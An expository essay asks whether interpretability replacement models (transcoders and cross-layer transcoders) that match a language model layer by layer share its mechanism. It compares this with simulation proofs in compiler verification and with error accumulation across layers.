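# Does matching every layer make a replacement model compute like the original?

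## Replacement models and the case for trusting layer-by-layer matching

A replacement model is a copy of a trained neural network in which researchers have swapped some hard-to-read components for more readable ones. They train each substitute to imitate the component it replaces. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a network produces its outputs, and researchers apply it mostly to language models. They trace how the substitutes influence one another and offer the result as an explanation of the original network.

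That last step needs an argument, because two machines can produce the same answers in different ways. The usual argument is that the substitutes match the original at every layer, not only at the end. Computer scientists use similar reasoning in simulation proofs, which show that a compiler is correct by matching two programs step by step.

### What happens in a transformer layer

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from the stream and adds a result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the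 starting vector and all the results added so far. Taken over all positions, the residual stream at a layer boundary is the model's whole state, because the later layers have no other input.

Each layer has two halves. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. If $h$ is the residual stream entering a layer, and we ignore some rescaling,

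$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

In the classic design the MLP layer has the form

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2.$$

Each row of $W_1$ belongs to one neuron. The neuron multiplies the incoming vector by its row, adds a constant, and applies the nonlinear function $\sigma$. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron then adds the matching column of $W_2$, scaled by its activation, to the stream. Without $\sigma$, the layer would amount to one matrix multiplication and a constant.

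Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property researchers call polysemanticity. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the usual explanation, which is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons and so spread each concept over many neurons.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that neurons in Google's Gemma 3 4B model are about as easy to interpret as the learned substitutes when the test uses only their highest activations. The neurons are harder to interpret than the substitutes when the test also includes weaker activations.

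### Transcoders

The first popular remedy for polysemantic neurons was the sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild a vector from inside the network out of a few active "features". This gives a readable list of what the vector contains, but it doesn't show how an MLP layer turned one set of features into the next. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains that one feature's effect on a later one may differ between prompts, because many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, sit between them. If an experiment on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, English surnames may not do the same.

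Their solution was to imitate the layer itself. A transcoder receives the MLP layer's input and predicts its output:

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

A feature is one entry of $z$. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, the encoder direction, determines when it becomes active, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the decoder direction, is what it then writes. Training minimises

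$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\|z(x)\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the gap between the layer's true output and the prediction. The second is a penalty on total feature activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error.

A transcoder is thus a classic MLP layer, but it is much wider and most of its features are inactive on any given input. The transcoders that *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses for the Qwen-3 models have 163,840 features each. Because each transcoder imitates a single layer, it is usually called a "per-layer" transcoder.

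Transcoders help researchers see how features connect. The direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it holds for every input. In one test, Dunefsky and colleagues used such connections to work out what a feature in the small model GPT-2 responds to, without looking at any of the text. They correctly guessed semicolons inside academic citations. Both the clues and the answer concerned the transcoder's features, so the test shows that a replacement can be readable but leaves open whether GPT-2's own layers recognise citations in the same way.

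Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the design at the AI company Anthropic. In their cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but may write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^{\ell}$ for the stream that features read at layer $\ell$, the feature activations are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}),$$

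where JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero and passes larger values through. The prediction for the MLP output $y^{\ell}$ adds up contributions from that layer's features and from all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

All layers train together on the loss

$$\sum_{\ell}\|\hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big).$$

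Here $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ concatenates all the decoder directions of feature $i$, and $c$ sets how sharply the penalty rises. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty is closer to a count of active features than to a sum of their strengths. A CLT can give shorter explanations than per-layer transcoders, which often produce a chain of near-identical features that each pass the same information up one layer. A CLT can replace such a chain with a single feature.

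In both designs, the training input $x$ comes from the original model. Researchers run the frozen language model over text, collect the vectors that enter and leave each MLP layer, and fit the transcoder to those pairs. They can also store the vectors and reuse them, an option that the software library *CLT-Forge* (2026) compares with recomputing them. Storage works only because the transcoder's outputs never become part of its inputs during training. If the layer-5 transcoder makes an error, the layer-6 transcoder is still trained on inputs that don't contain it.

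It does meet them once someone runs the replacement model as a whole. Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest CLT for an 18-layer model this way, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They deliberately made the test hard by excluding prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a much higher figure, 98.7%, for a model of 0.6 billion parameters. The models and prompts differ, though, so the gap is weak evidence of progress.

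### From describing contents to describing a computation

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic who co-wrote *Circuit Tracing*, thinks the field moved from autoencoders to transcoders without noticing how much had changed, and he includes himself in that criticism in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025). An autoencoder models representation by giving another way to write a vector that is really there. If the features make sense and add up to the vector, the description is valid, even if it proves clumsy for other purposes. A transcoder models computation, and its description can be wrong even when each feature has a clear meaning and the features together predict the layer's output on the training data, because they can reach that output by a different method. A different method may give different results on unfamiliar inputs, which is where people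 would most like to rely on an explanation.

Olah then offers a reason not to despair. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. Training compares every transcoder's prediction with the true residual stream at its own layer. A good replacement must therefore reproduce the original's intermediate results as well as its answer.
2. Between one comparison and the next, a transcoder applies only one nonlinearity, which leaves little room for a roundabout calculation.
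3. So the replacement's mechanism "can only diverge so far" from the original's.

He also compares this to sorting. There are many ways to sort a list, but requiring two sorting programs to have matching memory after every step would probably force them to be the same program.

Matching every layer is appealing because comparing intermediate steps can distinguish two methods that produce the same result. Suppose two textbook methods sort the list 3, 2, 1. Bubble sort swaps neighbours that are out of order, so the list becomes 2, 3, 1, then 2, 1, 3, then 1, 2, 3. Selection sort finds the smallest number and swaps it with the first, which gives 1, 2, 3 in one swap.

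However, the comparison depends on what is observed and on which inputs. On the list 3, 1, 2, both methods pass through 1, 3, 2 and then reach 1, 2, 3. An observer who saw only this input, and only the list after each swap, would think they were the same program. Olah's condition is stricter because it covers the whole memory, including the counters that track each program's place, after every operation.

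Transcoder training falls well short of this. One "step" is an entire MLP layer, with thousands of neurons working in parallel. The match is also only approximate. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for their best 18-layer CLT and 21.7% for the one they trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Training compares outputs only on the text in the training set. A CLT also fits the premise about single steps less well, because its features can bypass the layers in between, and trained CLTs sometimes skip intermediate steps that the original takes.

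Olah qualifies the argument in the next sentence, saying that one can construct examples where transcoders diverge anyway. He then builds one, in which a transcoder for a simple absolute-value layer memorises a repeated input that the layer itself treats like any other. He also asks readers to treat the note like a colleague's early thoughts at a lab meeting. The longer paper from March 2025 is equally guarded. It presents varied training data and per-layer targets as reasons to hope that the replacement will stay close to the original's methods, but says there is "no guarantee" of this, even with zero error on the training data, and so relies on testing individual explanations by experiment.

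So nobody cited here claims that matching layers proves that the mechanisms are the same, but researchers tend to drop this caution in daily use. The blog-post version of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* states that researchers trace circuits in the replacement model and "simply assume" that these represent the original accurately.

### Four ways to compute the same thing

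Part of the difficulty is that "computes the same" can mean at least four things.

- The two models give the same final outputs. One program multiplies by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school, and their products always agree.
- They have the same state at each layer. Two spreadsheets show the same number in every cell, subtotals included.
- Each state depends on earlier states in the same way. In both spreadsheets the grand total adds up the subtotals, so typing over a subtotal changes both totals alike; if one sheet added the raw entries instead, its total would not move.
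- Each layer contains the same parts. The formulas $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x-5) - 5$ both return $x$ for every $x$, yet they fail this standard, because the units in one switch on or off at 0 and those in the other at −5.

Two models with matching states also produce matching outputs, since a model computes its output from its last state. But models can produce the same outputs through different states, as the multiplication example shows. Matching states also don't show that the states depend on one another in the same way in both models. The two spreadsheets could agree in every cell, every day, until somebody overwrote a cell.

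There is some direct evidence on whether the parts of a replacement model correspond to parts of the original, and it is mixed. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that many features closely copy a single neuron, in both what they read and what they write. In late layers, these features account for roughly half of all feature activity. The remaining features vary more from one training run to the next, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each corresponds to something definite in the original layer.

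A researcher who draws a circuit from a replacement model makes a claim about dependence (this feature switched on that one) and often about parts as well. The training loss measures the distance between two vectors at each layer, on the training text, with the original's own state as the input. It doesn't measure dependence or parts, which leaves open which of the four kinds of sameness a small distance establishes.

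## How compiler verification relates two programs step by step

A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into instructions that a processor can run. Compilers have bugs, and the worst bugs silently turn a correct program into an incorrect one. Testing often misses them, so some computer scientists have built compilers that come with a mathematical proof that the translation is right. Like Olah's informal argument about transcoders, these proofs compare two programs one step at a time and draw a conclusion about the whole run, but they do so rigorously.

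Leroy presents one such compiler, CompCert, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*. It translates a large subset of C into code for the PowerPC, a processor popular in avionics, using 14 passes and eight intermediate languages. Leroy proved each pass correct separately, then combined the proofs into one for the whole translation. A program called Coq checks the proofs. The development took about three person-years and came to 42,000 lines, of which 14% define the compiler's algorithms and 76% prove them correct.

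### What the compiler has to preserve

Proving that a compiler preserves a program's meaning requires first deciding which facts about a run matter. Leroy counts only what somebody outside the computer could observe. This observable behaviour consists of the program's input and output operations, in order, and whether the program finishes, runs forever, or "goes wrong", for example by reading past the end of an array. The contents of memory during the run and the order of internal calculations do not count.

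Write $P \Downarrow B$ for "program $P$ can run with behaviour $B$". Let $P$ be the source program and $C$ the compiled one. The strictest condition is that they have exactly the same behaviours:

$$\forall B:\quad P \Downarrow B \iff C \Downarrow B.$$

Leroy rejects this two-way condition as too strong to use. C leaves some choices open, such as the order in which to evaluate the parts of an expression, so a source program may have several permitted behaviours while the compiled program has only one of them. Compilers may also delete computations whose results are never used. If one of these is a division by zero, the compiled program can run without error where the source program would have gone wrong.

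A more workable condition applies only to source programs that cannot go wrong, and asks that the compiled program do nothing that the source program does not allow:

$$P \text{ safe} \implies \big(\forall B:\ C \Downarrow B \implies P \Downarrow B\big).$$

This is an example of refinement, the relation between two programs when the more abstract one allows every observable behaviour of the more concrete one. CompCert's proof uses a third condition, which runs in the opposite direction:

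$$\forall B \notin \mathrm{Wrong}:\quad P \Downarrow B \implies C \Downarrow B.$$

The last condition is strong enough because Leroy considers only deterministic programs in deterministic surroundings, where each program has exactly one behaviour. If the source program's behaviour is also a behaviour of the compiled program, the compiled program can't have any others. The two weaker conditions are therefore equivalent, and the last one is easier to prove because the proof can follow the source program as it runs.

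An even weaker requirement is that the compiled program meet the same specification as the source program. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) gives the example of a specification that only requires printing a prime number. If the source program prints 7 and the compiled program prints 11, both meet the specification, but the compiler has not preserved the program's behaviour.

### The simulation argument

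To prove the last condition, Leroy breaks each run into states and steps. A state contains everything the program needs to continue: its place in the code, the values of its variables, the contents of memory and any unfinished function calls. A step leads from one state to the next. Some steps also produce an event $t$, such as printing a character, but most do not.

The proof then needs a relation between source states $s$ and compiled states $c$, written $s \sim c$. Three things must hold:

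- The initial states of the two programs are related.
- If $s \sim c$ and the source program can step from $s$ to $s'$ with event $t$, then the compiled program can step from $c$ to some $c'$ with the same event, and $s' \sim c'$.
- If $s \sim c$ and the source program has finished in state $s$ with some exit code, the compiled program has finished in state $c$ with the same code.

A relation that meets these conditions is a simulation relation. Textbooks draw the second condition as a square:

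$$\begin{array}{ccc} s & \sim & c \\ {\scriptstyle t}\,\big\downarrow & & \big\downarrow\,{\scriptstyle t} \\ s' & \sim & c' \end{array}$$

The proof assumes that the two programs' states are related (the top edge) and that the source program takes a step (the left side). It must then show that the compiled program also takes a step (the right side) and that the resulting states are related (the bottom edge). Leroy calls this pattern lock-step simulation because each source step corresponds to exactly one compiled step.

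The rest of the proof is by induction. Suppose the source program runs through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ and then stops, and the compiled program starts in a state $c_0$ with $s_0 \sim c_0$. By the square, the compiled program reaches a state $c_1$ with $s_1 \sim c_1$ and produces the same event as the source program. Applying the square again at $c_1$ gives $c_2$, and so on up to $c_n$. The two programs have then produced the same events in the same order, and by the third condition they have the same exit code. If the source program never stops, the square applies at every step, and the compiled program never stops either.

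The method is practical because nobody has to think about a whole run. The person writing the proof checks a single square for each kind of instruction, yet the conclusion covers every input and runs of any length. The blog post *where simulation came from* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Davide Sangiorgi, who attributes the technique's strength to this locality.

Many optimisations break the one-for-one pattern. Deleting a redundant instruction removes a step, and moving a value out to memory and back adds steps. Leroy therefore also allows squares in which one source step corresponds to several compiled steps, or to none. But if a source step can correspond to no compiled steps, every square can hold even though the source program runs forever and the compiled program does not. This can happen when the source program loops without printing anything and the compiled program is stuck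 in a single state that the relation links to every state of the loop. To rule this out, Leroy attaches a measure to the source states, such as a non-negative whole number. The measure must fall whenever the source program takes a step and the compiled program might not. Since it cannot fall forever, the compiled program must eventually take a step.

### Registers, and why the relation is the hard part

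None of this determines which relation to use. Leroy calls that choice the gist of a simulation proof, and CompCert's register allocation pass shows why.

Before this pass, the program keeps its intermediate values in an unlimited supply of imaginary registers. A real processor has only a few, so the compiler assigns each imaginary register $r$ to a real location $\varphi(r)$, either a hardware register or a slot in memory. Several imaginary registers may have to share a location. (Unverified code picks the assignment, and a small verified program checks it afterwards.)

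The obvious relation says that every imaginary register has the same value as its location. If $R$ gives the values in the source program and $R'$ those in the compiled program, that means

$$R(r) = R'(\varphi(r)) \quad \text{for all } r.$$

The obvious relation, that each source variable equals the contents of its assigned location, fails even for a tiny program. Suppose the source program sets $x = 4$, then $y = x + 3$, then $z = y \times 2$, and returns $z$. The compiled program can use one register for all three values, so the register contains 4, then 7, then 14. After the second instruction, $x$ is still 4 in the source program, but the register assigned to it contains 7. The relation is false at that point, even though the compiled program goes on to return the right answer.

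The mismatch is harmless because the program never reads $x$ again. Compiler writers call a register live at some point in the program if its current value may still matter, and dead if the program will never read the register again or will always overwrite it first. The relation that works asks for agreement only where it matters:

$$R(r) = R'(\varphi(r)) \quad \text{for all } r \text{ live at the current point.}$$

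Leroy says that once this relation is defined, the rest of the proof is a routine check of each kind of instruction. The relation also explains the usual rule that two registers live at the same time should typically not share a location. If they did, writing to one could destroy a value the program still needs from the other.

Transcoder training resembles the relation that failed, because the reconstruction error counts a discrepancy equally in every direction of a layer's output, whether or not a later layer would respond to it. This is stricter than compiler verification requires, since a replacement model could differ from the original in directions that don't affect any later computation and still give the same answers.

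### Refinement mappings and history variables

Sometimes no relation of the desired form exists until someone adds information to one of the programs. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, studied this problem for systems in general. To show that an abstract specification permits everything a concrete system visibly does, they use a refinement mapping, a function that takes each concrete state to one abstract state. The mapping must preserve the externally visible part of the state, take initial states to initial states, and turn each concrete step into either a permitted abstract step or no change. They add a further condition for requirements that something must eventually happen, such as that a queue eventually accepts a new item.

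Lamport and Merz (2017), in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, illustrate the method with what they call a "simple, useless example". A user enters whole numbers one at a time. The program replies "Hi" if the new number is the largest so far, "Lo" if it is the smallest, "Both" if it is both and "None" if it is neither. One version of the program stores the set of all numbers entered. Another stores only the smallest and the largest. Here is what happens if the user enters 5, 3, 8 and 4:

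| Input | Reply | Set in the first program | Minimum and maximum in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Both | {5} | 5, 5 |
| 3 | Lo | {3, 5} | 3, 5 |
| 8 | Hi | {3, 5, 8} | 3, 8 |
| 4 | None | {3, 4, 5, 8} | 3, 8 |

The two programs always give the same replies. We can map the first program's state to the second's by taking the smallest and largest members of the set. When the user enters a new number, the set's new minimum is the smaller of the old minimum and the new number, which is how the second program updates its minimum. The same is true of the maximum, so every step of the first program maps to a valid step of the second.

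No function maps the second program's states back to the first's. In the last two rows, the second program stores the same minimum and maximum, 3 and 8, but the first stores different sets, {3, 5, 8} and {3, 4, 5, 8}. A function can't return both sets for the same input. The second program has discarded information that the first keeps, though neither needs it to reply correctly.

The remedy is to give the second program an extra variable, $h$, that starts as the empty set and collects the inputs. When the program responds to a number $x$, it also performs the update

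$$h' = h \cup \{x\},$$

where $h'$ is the new value. Mapping the first program's set to $h$ then completes the proof. Lamport and Merz call $h$ a history variable. It is legitimate only under a strict rule: $h$ may record what the ordinary variables do, but it must not affect their current or future values. Updates to $h$ may read the minimum, the maximum and the input, but no update to those may read $h$. Someone who hides $h$ then gets back exactly the behaviours of the original program, so whatever the proof establishes about its visible behaviour holds for the program without $h$ as well. If $h$ could influence the replies, the proof would be about some other program.

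History variables are not always enough. Lamport recalls in a note on the 1988 paper that his colleague Jim Saxe found a simple counterexample. History variables can fail when the abstract specification makes a choice earlier than the concrete system does. Abadi and Lamport describe two systems that each display ten arbitrary values. One picks all ten before showing any, and the other picks each value as it shows it. An observer cannot tell them apart, but after the second system shows its first value, nothing in its state corresponds to the nine it has yet to pick. The solution is to add a prophecy variable, which contains a guess about what the system will do next. Adding it must not rule out any run that was possible without it, so every such run needs a version in which the guesses are correct.

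The original prophecy variables were hard to use. In *Prophecy Made Simple*, Lamport and Merz (2020) say they never managed to define one for a realistic example, and they offer a simpler kind that predicts which of several possible actions will come next. A separate technique adds idle steps to the concrete system when the abstract system needs more steps to do the same thing.

### Same behaviour does not mean same method

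The conclusion of a simulation proof covers only observable behaviour, and the two programs often work differently inside. CompCert, for example, removes calculations whose results the program never uses. Lamport and Merz's two programs are provably equivalent to an outside observer, but one keeps a growing set and the other keeps two numbers. Proving that compilation also preserves facts about how a program runs, such as which branches it takes, requires extra conditions.

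Robin Milner invented the technique and introduced the word "simulation" for this kind of relation. Sangiorgi describes Milner's aim as making it clear when two programs realise the same algorithm. In *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* (1971), Milner groups together programs that simulate each other, setting aside details such as how a program controls the order of its steps and how it presents its data. He calls these groups "approximations to the algorithms" that their members express.

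A lock-step simulation can relate two programs that work very differently. Suppose bubble sort and selection sort are both deterministic and print nothing until the end, with idle steps added so that both take the same number of steps on any given list. We can call two states related if the programs reach them after the same number of steps on the same input. The initial states are related, each step leads to another related pair, and the final answers agree because both programs sort correctly, so all three of Leroy's conditions hold. This simulation would be useless as a proof, since checking the last condition requires already knowing that the answers agree.

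A language model and its replacement have the same number of layers, so relating them doesn't require the idle steps. If their final outputs match on every prompt, pairing their states by prompt and layer gives a simulation relation, whatever the layers in between contain. Such a relation therefore exists whether or not the two models share a mechanism.

Abadi and Lamport prove more generally that, under three technical conditions, whenever one system implements another, adding suitable history and prophecy variables guarantees that a refinement mapping exists. Hesselink (2014), in *Eternity Variables to Prove Simulation of Specifications*, broadens the notion of simulation and proves that one specification implements another if and only if a suitable simulation exists between them. For software verification, these theorems mean that the method will not miss a true result for lack of a suitable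 relation. But if matching behaviour already guarantees that a simulation exists, finding one can't be evidence of anything more, including a shared mechanism.

Transcoder training aims for more than that, because it fixes the relation in advance as equality between the two residual streams at each layer. But equal states, like the matching cells of the two spreadsheets, can still come from different calculations. It is unsettled how different those calculations may be before they count as different methods. *On the Formalization of the Notion of an Algorithm* (Middelburg, 2024) treats an algorithm as a class of equivalent "proto-algorithms" and defines three candidate equivalences, but two of them serve only as bounds, and an appropriate equivalence should lie between them.

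### A tool for proofs or a claim about the network

Compiler verification and interpretability also use the relation for different purposes. Lynch and Vaandrager (1995) explain in *Forward and Backward Simulations* that people establish that a simulation exists to show that one system can do only what another can. For verification, any relation that passes the checks will do, and if two pass, the sensible choice is the one with the shorter proof. An engineer who relies on CompCert never needs to see the relation between registers and locations.

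This is why verifiers can use a device as odd as a prophecy variable, which contains facts about the future that no ordinary program can access. Lamport and Merz concede that adding one can make a specification "weird", but they consider this harmless because the resulting specification is used only to verify the system, not to describe it.

An interpretability researcher wants to describe the original model, so when they publish a circuit, its correspondence with that model is the finding. Suppose two training runs produce transcoders that match a layer equally well but use different features, as Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest they may. A compiler verifier could use whichever was more convenient, but the researcher would have two competing explanations of the same layer.

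A mapping can prove that two programs behave alike without correctly explaining how one of them works. With the history variable $h$ added, Lamport and Merz can soundly prove that the program that stores only a minimum and a maximum behaves exactly like the program that stores every number. Someone who read the mapping as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the minimum-and-maximum program remembers every number it has seen. That mistake is easy to catch, because deleting $h$ changes none of the replies. Deleting a feature from a replacement model usually does change the replacement's output, because the feature is a working part of the replacement. The original may still have no part that does the same job.

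## Approximate matching and the build-up of error across layers

Transcoder training follows the same plan as Leroy's square, with equality of the two residual streams as the relation. It checks, one layer at a time, that equal states before the layer lead to equal states after it. If every check were exact, the induction would apply here too. Both models start from the same token vectors, so their states would be equal after every layer, including the last.

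In practice the checks hold only approximately, and the argument fails as early as the second layer. Write $f_\ell$ for layer $\ell$ of the original model, including attention, and $g_\ell$ for the same layer with a transcoder in place of the MLP layer. Training compares $g_\ell(h_\ell)$ with $f_\ell(h_\ell)$, where $h_\ell$ is the original model's state on entering the layer. Machine-learning researchers call this teacher forcing. When the replacement model runs by itself, its second layer instead receives a state $\hat h_2$ that contains the first layer's error.

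Relaxing the relation from "equal" to "nearly equal" doesn't solve the problem. If two states count as related when they are at most 0.01 apart, a simulation proof has to show that every such pair leads to another pair at most 0.01 apart. A layer that passes on the error in its input and adds its own will usually break that rule.

### How fast the error can grow

A short calculation shows what the layer-by-layer errors do and don't guarantee. Let $\varepsilon_\ell$ be the transcoder's error on the original's state, that is, the distance between $g_\ell(h_\ell)$ and $f_\ell(h_\ell)$. Let $L_\ell$ be the largest factor by which $g_\ell$ can stretch the distance between two inputs, and let $\delta_\ell = \|\hat h_\ell - h_\ell\|$ be the gap between the two models on entering layer $\ell$. Inserting the intermediate point $g_\ell(h_\ell)$ splits the next gap in two:

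$$\delta_{\ell+1} = \|g_\ell(\hat h_\ell) - f_\ell(h_\ell)\| \;\le\; \underbrace{\|g_\ell(\hat h_\ell) - g_\ell(h_\ell)\|}_{\text{old error, passed on}} + \underbrace{\|g_\ell(h_\ell) - f_\ell(h_\ell)\|}_{\text{new error}} \;\le\; L_\ell\,\delta_\ell + \varepsilon_\ell.$$

The models start with no gap. If every layer has the same $L$ and $\varepsilon$, the gap after $n$ layers is therefore at most

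$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound depends enormously on $L$:

| Stretch per layer, $L$ | After 1 layer | After 6 layers | After 18 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.047 | 0.085 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 29.5 |

At $L = 0.9$ each layer shrinks the errors from earlier layers, and the total can never exceed 0.1 however deep the model is. At $L = 1$ the errors add up. At $L = 1.5$ the first layer's error alone can grow to almost 10 by the end. The reconstruction loss measures only the error each layer adds, which is the same in all three rows.

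It isn't obvious which row describes a real transformer. Each layer adds its result to a copy of its input, so an existing error passes through at full size unless the layer's contribution shrinks it. But Ameisen and colleagues note that the residual stream grows roughly exponentially with depth in many models, including their 18-layer one. Layers rescale the stream before using it, so an early error of fixed size would have less and less effect on later layers. The bound also describes the worst case at every layer, whereas real errors may partly cancel.

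We could instead split the gap at $f_\ell(\hat h_\ell)$. The bound then depends on how much the original's layers stretch differences, which researchers can study without a transcoder, but also on the transcoder's error on the drifted state $\hat h_\ell$. Both splits require knowing something about the replacement that training on the original's states doesn't establish.

### Four tests of an interpretation

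*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal et al., 2025) sets out what to check before accepting a step-by-step explanation of a network. It uses ideas from abstract interpretation, which analyses programs by running them on simplified values. The network is a sequence of steps $f_1, \dots, f_n$ and the explanation is a sequence of simpler steps $g_1, \dots, g_n$. The explanation may use symbols where the network uses vectors, so a function $\alpha_i$ translates the network's state after step $i$ into symbols, and $\gamma_i$ translates symbols back into a state.

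$F_i$ denotes the network's first $i$ steps run in sequence, and $G_i$ denotes the same for the explanation. The explanation is $\varepsilon$-accurate if four conditions, which Palumbo and colleagues call axioms, hold at every step $i$ for inputs $x$ drawn from a chosen distribution.

- Component equivalence: each step of the explanation gives the right result when fed the network's own state.

$$\Pr\big[\,\alpha_i(F_i(x)) = g_i(\alpha_{i-1}(F_{i-1}(x)))\,\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

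- Prefix equivalence: the explanation has the right state when all its steps so far have run on its own states.

$$\Pr\big[\,\alpha_i(F_i(x)) = G_i(\alpha_0(x))\,\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

- Component replaceability: swapping one step of the explanation into the network leaves the network's final output unchanged.

$$\Pr\big[\,F_n(x) = (f_n \circ \dots \circ f_{i+1})(\gamma_i(g_i(\alpha_{i-1}(F_{i-1}(x)))))\,\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

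- Prefix replaceability: swapping in all the steps up to $i$ leaves the output unchanged.

$$\Pr\big[\,F_n(x) = (f_n \circ \dots \circ f_{i+1})(\gamma_i(G_i(\alpha_0(x))))\,\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

For a per-layer transcoder no translation is necessary, because both models use the same residual stream. Component equivalence then becomes $g_i(F_{i-1}(x)) = F_i(x)$, which is what the training loss approximates. Prefix equivalence becomes $G_i(x) = F_i(x)$, which the loss doesn't measure at all. (The axioms demand exact equality, so applying them to vectors of real numbers requires rounding or some other rule for when two states count as the same.)

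The prefix condition is the stronger of the two equivalence conditions. If the explanation has the right state both before and after a step, that step must give the right result from the right state. So if every prefix test fails on at most 5% of inputs, every component test fails on at most 10%.

Going the other way, the guarantee gets weaker with every step. An input that passes all the component tests up to step $i$ also passes the prefix test there, by the same induction as in a compiler proof. An input can therefore fail the prefix test only if it fails at least one component test, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, a fact known as the union bound:

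$$\Pr[\text{prefix test fails at step } i] \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{i}\Pr[\text{component test fails at step } j] \;\le\; i\,\varepsilon.$$

With a 5% error per component and 20 components, the right-hand side is 100%, so the component tests guarantee nothing about the final state. This worst case can happen. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, the first component is wrong only on prompts 1 to 5, the second only on prompts 6 to 10, and so on, and that no later step repairs an earlier mistake. Every component is right on 95 prompts, yet the complete explanation is wrong on all 100. With the same component scores, about 36 prompts would come out right if the failures were independent, and 95 would if all 20 components failed on the same five prompts.

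For replaceability, Palumbo and colleagues could derive even this weak kind of bound only by assuming that every step of the network is invertible and that $\gamma_i$ exactly undoes $\alpha_i$.

### Two small networks

They then tried the axioms on a two-layer transformer that solves a logic puzzle called 2-SAT. Each input is a formula with up to five variables, written as a list of ten clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_3$". The network must determine whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause, and it is right on 99.76% of test formulas.

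Their explanation has three steps. The first layer groups the tokens into clauses. In the second layer, 34 of the 512 neurons check whether particular assignments satisfy the formula. The last step outputs "satisfiable" if any of the 34 is active. The middle step has two versions. In the simple one, a neuron is active when any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The detailed one gives each neuron a small decision tree, which can also express that certain assignments switch the neuron off.

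The first step matched the network on every test formula, but the middle step predicted the wrong set of active neurons on 18.2% of formulas in the detailed version and 30.9% in the simple one. (These and the other error rates are the upper ends of 95% confidence intervals.) When the whole explanation ran by itself, its final answer differed from the network's on only 1.28% of formulas in the detailed version and 0.29% in the simple one. Comparing only final answers would therefore favor the simple version, even though it describes the neurons less accurately.

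The replaceability results also depended on the values used to put the explanation's predictions back into the network. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active if its value exceeded 0.5, but they set each neuron predicted to be active to 2. Using 0.5 instead changed the network's answer on 24.9% of formulas in the detailed version, compared with 1.28% when using 2.

To see what the component tests miss, they damaged the explanation's first step so that it had a 1% chance of replacing each clause with a random one. The table gives the detailed version's error rates before and after this change.

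| Test | Clauses | Neurons | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component equivalence, before | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.43% |
| Component equivalence, after | 9.42% | 18.2% | 0.43% |
| Prefix equivalence, before | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.28% |
| Prefix equivalence, after | 9.55% | 21.2% | 3.15% |

The component tests detect the damage only at the step where it occurs. The second and third steps score the same as before because the test feeds them the network's undamaged state. The prefix tests show the errors spreading from step to step, and the error in the final answer more than doubles.

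The union bound is also far off here, this time as an overestimate. Adding the three component errors after the damage gives 28%, while the measured error is 3.15%. Many mistakes in the middle disappear at the last step, because one active neuron is enough for a "satisfiable" answer and it often doesn't matter which. So component scores can't replace running the whole explanation, whether one reads them optimistically or adds them up as a worst case.

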